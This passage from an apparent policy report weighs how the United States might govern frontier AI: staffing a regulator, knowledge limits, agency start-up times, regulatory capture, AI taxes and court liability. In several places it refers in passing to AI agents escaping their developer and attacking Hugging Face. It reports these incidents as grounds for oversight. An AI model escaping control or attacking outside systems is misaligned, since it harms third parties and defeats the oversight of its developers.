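Special hiring rules let an agency recruit faster and pay more than the usual limit, and NIST already has some of this authority for senior researchers. But most people who understand frontier models learned about them at a developer. The British government made hiring researchers from the leading companies a performance target for its institute. Such recruits may own shares in a former employer, have friends there or hope to go back. An agency can make them sell the shares, keep them off their old employer's cases and bar them from returning for a year or two, but each condition will put off some good candidates. Recruits may also be removed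 for political reasons. Transformer's account attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments and some nonprofits. Winter and Bullock suggest extending it to private companies and creating a "reserve corps" of outside experts for emergencies. Borrowing staff is probably the quickest way to get experts into government, but a researcher on loan from OpenAI would have a conflict of interest, because OpenAI would decide their next promotion. Google would also object if that researcher inspected its unreleased models. Staff from companies could safely write tests and teach officials how models work, while permanent employees judged the models. Staff on loan from other agencies would have no such conflict, though their own agency could call them back in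 the middle of an investigation.

### What a regulator cannot know

Even a well-staffed regulator might not know enough. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much useful knowledge is scattered among people who know their own circumstances and can't easily pass it on to a central planner. Amodei drew the lesson that regulators often misjudge complicated trade-offs, so their rules can be burdensome and still fail. An official deciding how long developers must test a model, for example, would need to know what each week of delay costs and which tests the engineers trust.

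But Hayek was writing about planning a whole economy, where millions of people each hold a little of the knowledge. About five companies hold most of the knowledge about frontier AI, so a duty to report can give a regulator much of it. A safety regulator also needs to know less than a planner, since it only has to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release. But the developer may not know that either. Winter and Bullock point out that AI systems can have abilities their makers don't at first know about.

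David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government can easily change the course of a new technology but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology and changing it has become expensive.

California's SB 1047 illustrates the first half of the dilemma. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, a threshold that seemed sensible when the legislature passed it in 2024. Winter and Bullock note that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes earlier research, but a legislature would still have needed a new bill to change the threshold. Anthropic's customers experienced the second half in June, when the government restricted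 Fable 5 after they had started to rely on it.

Amodei's example comes from Anthropic's own voluntary safety rules. He wrote that when a company fixes a list of requirements for future models, the ones that matter very little can easily take up 95 per cent of its compliance work, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. The 95 per cent is an impression, and it comes from a company that would have to obey any regulation. Still, Anthropic could rewrite its list when it noticed the problem, and a legislature would find that much harder.

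Requiring AI companies to report is the least burdensome way to inform a regulator. Winter and Bullock describe a rule the Biden administration proposed, under which about five companies would each have emailed the Commerce Department roughly once every few months. No AI company objected to the basic idea, but the government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the order it was based on. In August, after the summer's escapes, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said that voluntary reporting had proved insufficient and called for mandatory reporting and a power to investigate serious incidents.

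A regulator that relies on reports learns only what somebody thought to ask about. An evaluator who works inside a company can notice that engineers have stopped trusting a test or that nobody reads the monitoring alerts at weekends. The SAFE draft would put government evaluators inside companies, and they could also tell the regulator which requirements waste effort.

Sunset clauses would clear out useless rules, but only 27 bills became law in 2023, so Congress might not renew the useful ones in time. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update definitions and thresholds itself. That would be faster, but it would give unelected officials more power over a major industry, and the Supreme Court has been limiting how much of that power Congress can hand over.

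### How long a new agency takes

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shows how slowly an agency can start even with strong political support. Congress created it in July 2010, after the financial crisis, and it opened a year later with duties and some staff transferred from existing regulators. The Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013. The bureau's main rule against risky mortgages took effect in January 2014, three and a half years after the law passed.

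The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in January 1975, about three months after President Ford signed the law that created it. It could start quickly because it took over staff and rules from the old Atomic Energy Commission. The European Union had fewer existing staff and rules to draw on, and the European Commission's full powers over model providers began two years after the AI Act entered into force in August 2024.

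By these standards the SAFE draft's 18 months are ambitious, but may be too long. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial, deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Even if the SAFE draft became law on 3 January 2027, the new Congress's first day, most of its measures would not begin until July 2028.

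The forecasters could be wrong. Before this update, even the one who expected such AI soonest gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029, and a forecast that has moved so far could move back. But if Congress builds the agency five years too early, it wastes some money, which is a much smaller mistake than building it a year too late and having nobody ready to examine the most dangerous models when they arrive.

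Governments act fastest when they already have a law to use. Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT about four months after its launch, using a years-old European privacy law. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under export law three days after Fable 5 went on sale. But neither law was written for frontier AI, and the export law in particular fitted it poorly.

The SAFE draft's early emergency power would fit better. Congress could give CAISI money and hiring powers on the same day, so the Commerce Secretary would have evidence to act on while the rest of the system was being set up.

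### Do costly rules protect the largest developers?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. For example, suppose complying with an AI law costs $10 million a year. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 per cent of it on compliance, while a rival with $100 million would spend 10 per cent. The large developer might welcome the law for that reason alone.

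This has happened in other industries. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could fly between states, kept new airlines off the main national routes from 1938 until deregulation in 1978. More recently, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied how more than 27,000 websites used outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms. In the week after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, the websites used 15 per cent fewer of these suppliers for EU visitors, and the supplier market became 17 per cent more concentrated, largely to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising.

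There is less evidence from AI, and most of it concerns companies' motives. OpenAI called for licensing in 2023, and the leading developers have all published plans for a federal law. But the technology industry also lobbied to weaken California's bills, which suggests it does not want heavy rules to crush small rivals. The more likely danger seems to be a light law that every large company can accept. ARI was addressing this danger when it insisted that those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them.

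Thresholds address much of the worry about startups. The state laws put most of their duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so the hypothetical $10 million programme would take at most 2 per cent of the revenue of any company that faces them in full. A challenger that grows past the thresholds loses some of this protection. Thresholds based on computing power also go out of date as methods improve.

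LawAI has proposed a different safeguard: a rule would take effect only once AI could do the compliance work cheaply. In its example, the Commerce Secretary would first have to find that an automated tool could determine whether the law covers a model, with error rates of no more than 1 per cent and for no more than $10,000 per model. Small firms could then comply almost as easily as large ones. LawAI acknowledges that a Secretary who disliked the rule could delay the finding.

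### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock, who both work at LawAI, propose that governments build institutions, information channels and legal authority now while holding back on restrictive rules. They call this strategy "radical optionality". They reason that AI might transform society within ten years, that nobody knows how, and that some government oversight will be unavoidable. Hiring experts, setting up secure testing and designing lawful powers takes years, so a government that waits for certainty will start too late.

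In the United States, they would begin by giving CAISI a basis in statute, more money and a wider mandate. They would require reports to the government as well as public disclosure, and protect employees who report serious dangers even when nobody has broken a law. The government would write voluntary security standards to help developers protect model weights from theft, and could make compliance a condition of federal contracts. Congress would leave state laws alone until it had settled on a federal approach to replace them.

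The "radical" part is that Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost without limit on such preparation, even if there is a 95 per cent chance that the money is wasted. On those odds, IFP's $84 million for CAISI would be worth spending if success prevented more than $1.7 billion of harm. That is not much more than the property damage that counts as a catastrophe under California's SB 53.

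Libertarians object that a government given new powers will look for reasons to use them. Bullock takes this seriously and can't promise that nobody will abuse the powers, but he expects companies to prefer a competent regulator to a panicked one if the public suddenly demands action. He and Winter also left broad emergency powers off their list, because a government could use them to punish its opponents. But they accept that the classic catastrophes require the executive to act quickly and decisively, so a government that followed their list alone might see a disaster coming and have no good legal means of stopping it.

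Radical optionality does too little for people who want strict rules now, as Bullock concedes. ARI complained in the summer that no law yet required a developer's safety practices to match the risks, and radical optionality wouldn't change that for now. Amodei, who had also wanted to wait for evidence, decided in June that it was time to stop waiting. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face a month later. Winter and Bullock could fairly reply that a licensing office without skilled testers wouldn't know which models to refuse, so even the strictest law needs the institutions they want to build.

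One reader of Bullock's article pointed to *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court ruling of 29 June, after which the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. If the same applies to a new AI agency, one president could build up an expert staff and the next could drive it out. Another reader liked Bullock's strategy but thought the harder part would be deciding when to use the powers it creates. Winter and Bullock mention rules that take effect only when a stated event occurs, but they don't say which events should count. Congress could list some events in law, such as a second escape like the one in July, and require CAISI to announce within 30 days whether one had happened.

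## What would taxes on AI do, and who would collect them?

A new AI regulator would have to hire testers and write rules before it could do much. A tax could start sooner, because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) already collects taxes from large AI companies in the United States. The agency can demand their records, penalise late payment and seize assets, and companies can dispute their bills in court.

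*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) distinguishes three purposes for taxing AI: sharing the gains with people who lose out, paying for oversight, and making companies bear the cost of the harm they may cause. These purposes can conflict. A tax that deterred developers from dangerous training runs would raise little money. If a tax paid for pensions, the government would have a reason to keep AI companies growing.

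### What the money would be for

Most proposals to tax AI aim to share the gains from it. Governments rely heavily on taxing wages, and AI may replace much of the work that earns them. Suppose wages make up 60 per cent of national income and the government takes a quarter of them, which is 15 per cent of the total. If wages shrink to 20 per cent of national income, the same rate brings in only 5 per cent. If the economy also tripled in size, the tax would raise the same sum as before, but many more people would need support.

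In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) ask how governments should adapt if machines could do essentially all valuable work. They describe two stages. In the first, people earn little from work but still consume most of what the economy produces, so governments should mainly tax consumption. In the second, autonomous AI systems also use a growing share of resources for purposes that benefit no human, and governments have to tax the systems' capital directly. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at about 4 per cent. A 4 per cent tax on $100 trillion of such capital would raise $4 trillion a year.

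Korinek and Lockwood disclose that Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council and that the company had no input into the analysis. They also accept that mass displacement is not certain. The case for large new payments still rests mostly on a forecast. In June, Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) pointed to weaker employment growth among entry-level workers in the most exposed occupations. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory saw no significant effect of AI on the United States so far. These findings are compatible, because a change among young programmers may barely show in national figures.

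Paying for regulators requires far less money. The $84 million that IFP thought CAISI needed each year is about 0.12 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its latest quarterly rate. A levy at that percentage on every large developer would also leave money for defences, such as better security at hospitals or faster vaccine production. But tax money normally goes into the general budget, so Congress would have to earmark it. Faivre and Cen cite California, which raised its tobacco tax in 2016 and set aside part of the revenue for public programmes, including school lessons on the dangers of tobacco.

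### Taxes on profits and capital gains

The easiest change to administer would be a higher rate on income that the IRS already taxes. In April, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper in which OpenAI suggested higher taxes on corporate income, on the capital gains of the rich (profits from selling assets such as shares), or on "sustained AI-driven returns". Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reason, which is that AI could erode the tax base that funds programmes such as Social Security and Medicaid.

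OpenAI gave no rates for its proposed AI taxes and no way to collect them, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". The investor Vinod Khosla was more specific. He would tax capital gains like ordinary income and, as Fortune (2026) reported, exempt people who earn under $100,000 from federal income tax.

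The United States taxes income from capital more lightly than income from work. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate that the richest fifth of households would pay about 15 per cent on new capital income from AI, compared with an average of 25.9 per cent on all their income. In their most disruptive scenario, AI adds a percentage point a year to productivity growth for 30 years. Federal debt would then end up lower than otherwise by 49 per cent of GDP if all the extra income went to capital, and by 94 per cent of GDP if the same households received part of it as wages.

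Congress could narrow this gap with ordinary tax law. Dynan and colleagues cite proposals to raise the corporate rate and to end a rule that erases the taxable gain on assets when their owner dies. But they note that higher taxes on capital discourage saving and investment, and that capital can move abroad.

A special tax on AI companies' profits is popular because it seems to fall on the winners, but those companies may not have profits yet. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, even though its revenue had grown from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year. The company mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts, according to Fortune's November report on its accounts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares.

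A company's tax accounts differ from its published ones, but if the IRS had taxed that quarter's operating result, it would have collected nothing, whatever the rate. American companies can also deduct past losses from later profits. At the normal corporate rate of 21 per cent, a loss of $567 million could save Anthropic up to $119 million in later tax.

Once profits arrive, Korinek and Lockwood would tax "rents", the part of a return beyond what investors needed to justify investing. If investors put $100 billion into a developer and would have accepted a return of $8 billion a year, but they get $20 billion, the rent is $12 billion a year. In theory, the government could take most of that without discouraging investment.

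In practice, a high return may only be fair compensation for risk. If nine out of ten AI ventures fail, investors will fund all ten only if they expect the one that succeeds to make a fortune, and a heavy tax on that fortune would discourage them. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge this difficulty. A true rent tax would also have to compensate investors for losses at the same rate as it taxes gains, which governments rarely manage.

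### Taxes on revenue, tokens and computing power

A 3 per cent levy on revenue would have raised about $510 million from Anthropic in the third quarter. It would have nearly doubled the company's operating loss, to $1.08 billion, unless Anthropic had increased its prices by about 3 per cent without losing customers.

A levy on revenue does not vary with profit. If two developers each had $1 billion of revenue, a 3% levy would charge both $30 million, even if one made a profit of $300 million and the other made $10 million. The first would owe a tenth of its profit and the second three times its profit. Exempting the first $500 million of revenue would protect small firms, but not a large challenger that is still losing money.

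A token tax is a tax on AI usage, measured in tokens, the chunks of text, often shorter than a word, that a language model reads and writes. The businessman Mark Cuban has proposed a charge per token, and the Michigan politician Mallory McMorrow included a "Token Tax" in a plan to protect workers. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of token taxes, rates them as easy to audit and less harmful to innovation than a corporation tax. Providers already count tokens to bill their customers, so an auditor could start from their invoices.

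*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) argues that a token count measures the wrong thing and that a provider can redefine the token. A company that packed twice as much text into each token would halve its tax bill without changing its service. The paper argues instead for a levy on the value that AI produces, or a withholding tax on AI companies' excess profits as the money leaves the country. Both would be harder to avoid by redefining a unit, but an official would have to decide what the AI was worth.

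Economists also disagree about whether businesses should pay. Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens only when the final consumer buys them. Taxing a hospital on the AI that reads its scans makes care more expensive and discourages a useful investment. But Faivre and Cen consider a tax on companies' use of AI because that is how AI replaces workers. A tax limited to consumers would also leave much of the market untaxed. Anthropic, for example, sells mainly to businesses.

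Exempting businesses from AI taxes makes sense if the government only wants revenue, but taxing them makes more sense if it wants to slow job losses. Korinek and Lockwood accept that taxes can steer companies towards technologies that help workers, but expect this to stop working once labour has lost most of its value.

A token tax has a more basic fault as a remedy for catastrophic risk, because developers pay it only on the tokens they sell. Faivre and Cen point out that it would mostly miss training. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running inside OpenAI, so the company would have paid no extra tax for them.

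A tax on computing power would apply to training and internal use. Officials could tax the hours that advanced chips run or the sale of computing time. Taxing only sales would favour companies that own their data centres, so Faivre and Cen suggest that a broader version could charge for each unit of computing used, including a company's use of its own data centres. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly save compute taxes for their second stage, because until then the taxes would discourage productive investment. But discouraging investment is the aim if the tax is meant to slow dangerous training. A compute tax would also encourage developers to get the same abilities from less computing, which could bring dangerous models within reach of smaller groups.

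The effect of AI taxes on inequality depends heavily on who gets the revenue. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that a tax on capital, including computing hardware and robots, reduces income inequality in the short run if the government pays the proceeds to everyone as a basic income. The reduction is smaller if the money subsidises wages, and inequality rises if it subsidises AI.

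### A tax equal to the expected harm

A Pigouvian tax, named after the English economist Arthur Pigou, charges a company for the damage it does to others. If a tonne of smoke does $10 of damage, the factory pays $10 a tonne and will install any filter that removes smoke for less than $10 a tonne. For a catastrophe that has not happened, the tax would equal the expected harm, which is its probability multiplied by the loss.

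The table assumes a loss of $1 trillion, equivalent to about 77,000 deaths at $13 million each, roughly the value that American agencies use when they weigh the benefits of safety rules. It shows the tax on one developer at three assumed probabilities and compares it with revenue of $68 billion a year, Anthropic's third-quarter rate.

| Assumed yearly probability | Yearly tax | Share of $68 billion revenue |
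|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | 0.15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | 1.5% |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | 15% |

Each tenfold change in the probability changes the tax tenfold. At the lowest figure, the developer would hardly notice the tax. At the highest, the developer might raise its prices sharply or stop training its most dangerous models. Informed people disagree about these probabilities by more than a factor of ten, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to estimate them from. The loss is just as uncertain. A disaster ten times as deadly would also multiply the tax by ten, and there is no agreed way to put a price on human extinction.

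Faivre and Cen, who favour AI taxes in general, concede that rare catastrophes are hard to quantify in advance. Korinek and Lockwood do not analyse taxes meant to steer behaviour, including any aimed at existential risk, and Dynan and colleagues do not examine regulation or national security. Current research on the economics of AI taxation therefore covers lost wages much more than catastrophes.

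Even a correct average would not be enough, because the tax gives a developer a reason to be careful only if its own bill falls when it becomes safer. If Anthropic halved a risk of 1 in 1,000, it should save $500 million a year, but someone would have to verify the improvement. The IRS could not do that itself and would need an estimate from CAISI or a similar body. With so much money at stake, the developer would have a strong incentive to challenge that estimate in court.

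The tax also puts no upper limit on danger. A developer that expected to earn $50 billion from a model could pay $10 billion in tax and release it. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that if damage rises steeply once an activity passes some point, capping the activity is safer than taxing it, because a mistake in the tax rate can be ruinous. A model that can help an amateur build a biological weapon seems to fit that case, so licensing and stop orders suit it better than a tax.

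A cruder tax could still help. Congress could set a flat charge on very large training runs and give a discount for precautions an inspector can see, such as strong protection for model weights or monitoring of internal agents. If the full charge was $1 billion and good security reduced it by 30 per cent, a developer would save money by spending less than $300 million a year on that security. This would not require agreement on the probability of a catastrophe. The government would also collect the money before any disaster, whereas liability, another way to price risk, usually makes a company pay only afterwards.

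### Who would collect the taxes, and who could escape them?

The IRS is a natural collector for most of these taxes, but its staff are better at auditing accounts than inspecting chips. The agency also lost about a quarter of its workforce in the first half of 2025, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate, its internal watchdog. A tax on profits or revenue would add work that the remaining staff already know how to do. A compute tax would require technical help from the Commerce Department, and a risk tax would require even more help.

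| Tax | Likely collector | What it would measure | Who would probably bear the cost | Main way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital gains and all profits | IRS | Sales of assets; company accounts | Shareholders, and some workers if investment falls | Delaying sales; booking profits abroad |
| AI companies' excess profits | IRS | Profits from AI above a normal return | Mostly shareholders | Attributing profits to other businesses |
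| Revenue | IRS | Sales of AI services | Mostly customers | Bundling AI with other products |
| Tokens | IRS, or states through sales tax | Tokens billed | Mostly customers | Redefining tokens; building models in-house |
| Computing power | IRS with the Commerce Department | Chip-hours or purchases of computing time | Developers at first, then customers | Training abroad |
| Expected harm | IRS, using a technical agency's estimate | Probability and size of a loss | Developers at first, then customers | Disputing the estimate; training abroad |

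Bundling complicates these taxes because large companies rarely sell AI by itself. If a firm charges $30 a month for office software with an AI assistant, someone has to decide whether the AI accounts for $5 of that or $20. Faivre and Cen consider the difficulty of defining AI a persistent problem for every tax of this kind.

Companies can move profits out of a country more easily than they can move data centres. A developer might assign the rights in its models to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, then pay that subsidiary royalties so that the profit appears there. Dynan and colleagues think digital businesses may be especially able to do this. Building a data centre abroad takes years, but a company could rent computing power there much sooner.

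International rules only partly help. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits of large multinationals, which makes tax havens less attractive. The United States never adopted the system, and in January 2026 the countries agreed to exempt US-based groups from much of it. A minimum tax on profits also raises little from a company that reports a loss.

Other governments would want a share too. Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed place of business there, so a developer could serve German customers from Virginia and owe Germany no tax on its profits. In 2019 France got around this limit by imposing a 3 per cent tax on the revenue of large digital companies. The United States called the tax discriminatory and threatened tariffs on French goods. A European levy on AI revenue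 would probably provoke the same dispute, since most of the companies paying it would be American.

Taxes on consumption are the hardest for companies to escape by moving, because their customers stay where they are. Many countries already make foreign sellers of digital services collect sales tax. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, objects that an American tax on AI would make untaxed foreign models more attractive, and that enforcing it would require surveillance. His first point is a strong objection to a tax that covers only American developers. A tax on everything sold to American customers would apply equally to Chinese and American providers, although the government would have trouble taxing a free model that people download and run at home.

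### How the money would reach people

Distributing the money would be easier than raising it. The IRS sent out most of the pandemic relief payments in 2020 and 2021, and the Social Security Administration pays about 70 million people every month. But Dynan and colleagues calculate that a basic income of $15,000 a year for everyone would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest.

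AI companies alone could not pay for the basic income. A 3 per cent levy on Anthropic would raise about $2 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, or $6 for each American. In his January essay, Amodei imagined AI companies, chipmakers and perhaps the businesses built on AI one day earning a total of $3 trillion a year. A 3 per cent levy on that would raise about $265 a person, and even their entire revenue would not be enough. In June, Amodei suggested two sources of money, taxes on AI companies and a higher capital gains tax. Only the capital gains tax might have a broad enough base, and only if AI had made the whole economy much richer.

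Korinek and Lockwood's consumption tax has a broader base and also reaches existing wealth. They show that a constant consumption tax at a rate *t* has the same effect as taxing wages, and existing capital once, at a rate of *t*/(1 + *t*). A 25 per cent consumption tax therefore works like a 20 per cent tax on wages plus a one-time 20 per cent levy on the wealth people already own. But rich people pay the levy only as they spend, and some will never spend most of their money.

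Public ownership would give people a share of the gains more directly. The Next Web (2026) compared the public wealth fund in OpenAI's April paper to Alaska's Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue. OpenAI's fund would invest in AI companies and in businesses that adopt AI, and the AI companies would contribute part of the starting money. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, public wealth builds up if the government saves the returns, while paying them out reduces inequality sooner but leaves the public with no stake.

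Anthropic prefers individual accounts as a first step. The federal government already puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. Anthropic would make these accounts permanent, allow them to hold shares in AI companies, and extend them to adults, starting with those whose jobs are most exposed to AI. It admits that the accounts grow too slowly to help anyone who loses a job soon. At 7 per cent a year, $1,000 becomes about $3,400 after 18 years.

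Anthropic ties its other proposals to the unemployment rate. At around 5 per cent, it would add measures such as wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job. At around 10 per cent, it would support extending unemployment benefits and introducing rules to slow the displacement of workers, provided the rules applied to every firm. New taxes would follow only if unemployment passed its historical peaks. Anthropic lists taxes on capital gains, consumption, tokens, computing or revenue as candidates, but it is "not yet ready to advocate" them. The company says it is willing to pay its fair share, but it has not proposed a figure.

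### The bills and their chances

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June. It would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The office values the resulting fund at $7 trillion, so a 5 per cent yearly dividend would come to $350 billion, or just over $1,000 a person.

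A tax paid in shares can collect something of value from an AI company that has no profits, because investors may value the company highly while it loses money. A defence of the idea published by the LPE Project, a website on law and political economy, treats the tax as an ordinary use of Congress's taxing power. Opponents would probably call it a seizure of property, and the courts would have to decide who is right.

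Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* explains that the bill would cover companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI. The Commerce Secretary would adjust a computing threshold each year for companies that develop or sell models. A company that also ran other businesses would have 90 days to split off its AI business, and the two could not share owners, lenders, officers or directors. That deadline looks impossible for Google, which uses the same models and data centres for search, advertising and AI services. A company that failed to hand over its shares would still owe them, but the added penalty would be only $1 million.

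Critics told The Center Square that the bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive AI work abroad. The bill has rules against companies that reincorporate overseas, but they would do little to stop founders from starting their next company in another country. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the government can't be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns. This is a serious problem for safety because if every voter received $1,000 a year from AI profits, a regulator that halted a profitable model would cut voters' income.

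Roll Call (2026) judged in June that the bill was unlikely to pass under Republican control of Congress. That control ends in January, but the bill lapses with the old Congress, and President Trump could veto a new version. He signed an order in February 2025 calling for a national wealth fund, though not one aimed at AI. DeHaven noted that no formal fund had followed.

Faivre and Cen mention two less developed proposals. Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would use money from technology companies to help workers and pay for infrastructure, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that takes account of data centres' energy use. Virginia's legislators have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, which may help with the cost of power but has little to do with catastrophic risk.

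The Senate can pass tax bills with a simple majority through a process called budget reconciliation, while most other bills, including the licensing bills in Congress, need 60 of its 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Faivre and Cen therefore see taxes as one of the more realistic ways for Congress to act. But the president can still veto a reconciliation bill, and Senate rules keep out provisions that have only an incidental effect on the budget. Congress could use reconciliation to create a levy that pays for CAISI, but probably not to give CAISI the power to block a model.

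### Can redistribution help to prevent a catastrophe?

A yearly dividend would not stop a terrorist from using AI to design a virus, and it would not help a developer notice that its agents had escaped. Someone worried mainly about mass death could fairly conclude that basic incomes and wealth funds belong in a different debate and draw political attention away from safety laws.

Amodei replies that democracy works partly because the economy needs ordinary people, so governments have to listen to them. If AI did most of the work, a few very rich people could control policy while everyone else lost their leverage. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2 per cent of American GDP, which would be roughly $600 billion today. Elon Musk had about $700 billion in January. People with that much money could pay for campaigns against every safety law that affected their companies.

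Redistribution would therefore support other remedies, since a public with some economic power is better able to demand a strong regulator and keep it. The argument is plausible, but the effect would take decades. A developer could release a dangerous model in 2027, long before a new wealth fund had changed who holds power in Washington.

A consumption tax would do little to limit the political influence of the wealthy, because it leaves a fortune intact until its owner spends it. A tax on capital gains or large inheritances would do more. Dynan and colleagues add that public ownership may last longer than a tax, because a narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate but would find it harder to give away shares that belong to the public.

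Public ownership can concentrate power too. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, so a seven-member commission would vote his fund's shares. The commissioners could directly prevent a catastrophe by voting to halt a dangerous project. But the president would nominate them, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* he might also be able to dismiss them, which could give one person half the votes at every leading developer. Individual accounts, or a fund that never voted, would spread the wealth without that danger, but the public couldn't use them to slow AI down.

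Amodei also fears social breakdown. He warns billionaires that if they don't support a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". Mass unemployment could weaken a government while it was dealing with a pandemic or a wave of cyberattacks. So far there is little sign of mass unemployment in the employment figures, which is an argument for preparing the payments now and starting them later.

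Dynan and colleagues suggest that Congress could pass a law under which the government starts to buy shares for the public once capital's share of national income rises above a set level. They point out that if Congress waits for proof, the people who gained most from AI would by then be better able to block the law. An automatic trigger would take effect without another vote, but Congress would have to choose the level carefully, since statisticians publish the official figures months late and often revise them.

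## Could courts and insurers do a regulator's work?

A tax on expected harm requires an official to estimate the chance of a disaster in advance, whereas under liability a court waits for the damage and makes whoever is responsible pay for it. The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). On 9 October the SI Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy all the harm, but it threatened consequences without specifying them (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

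Suppose a flaw in a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 million of damage to outsiders. A developer that would have to pay for all of it expects to lose $5 million, so it should fix the flaw if the repair costs less than that. It could add monitoring, delay the release or sell a weaker model, and no agency has to know which is best. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is the best-known advocate of this approach. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he argues that developers understand their own systems far better than regulators do, and that liability gives them a reason to use what they know.

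Courts also exist already. Judges can award damages and seize assets, each side can force the other to hand over documents, and higher courts correct mistakes. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Ryan Clarkson, whose firm sues AI companies, said that with Washington gridlocked, firms like his can act almost like "private attorneys general". But private lawyers usually take a case only if the client has provable losses and the defendant can pay.

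### What a claimant must prove

In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a harm the law compensates. Proving the failure of care is often the hardest part. Weil points out that when a driver hits someone, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk. A court would probably likewise ask whether a developer ran the usual tests, not whether it should have built the model at all. If OpenAI had run those tests and a criminal then bypassed the safeguards to operate a huge scam, Weil thinks the company would probably escape liability, even if its engineers had known the safeguards were weak.

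Under strict liability, the claimant has to prove that an activity caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Someone who keeps a tiger or blasts with dynamite must pay for the injuries that result, however careful they were, because the law treats these activities as abnormally dangerous. Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI the same way. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to do so under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Most claimants would then have to show that a company was careless, and the industry has barely settled what counts as reasonable care. The safety frameworks that state laws now require may help claimants, since a company that broke its own framework would find it harder to call its conduct reasonable.

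Product liability lies between the two. A claimant must show that a product was defective, for example because of a dangerous design or a missing warning. According to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would apply product liability law to AI systems and let the U.S. attorney general, state attorneys general and private parties sue.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, a judge can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. The directive also ends member states' option to cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products. But it protects only individuals, so a company like Hugging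 Face could not use it to recover its own losses.

AI agents that act on their own create a further gap in liability. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to a program. Weil warned, as Stanciuc reported, that if an agent did something that would send a person to court, nobody might be legally responsible. It is also unclear how courts would divide the blame between the developer and the business using the agent. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops developers and users from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still use other defences, such as an intervening cause, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

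### Harm that no company could pay for

Even a perfect court can't collect more than a company has. Suppose a developer has $100 billion that creditors could seize, and runs a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of causing a disaster. The table shows how its incentive changes with the size of the disaster.

| Damage | Expected harm per year | Developer's expected payment per year | Most it would spend per year to halve the risk |
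|---|---|---|---|
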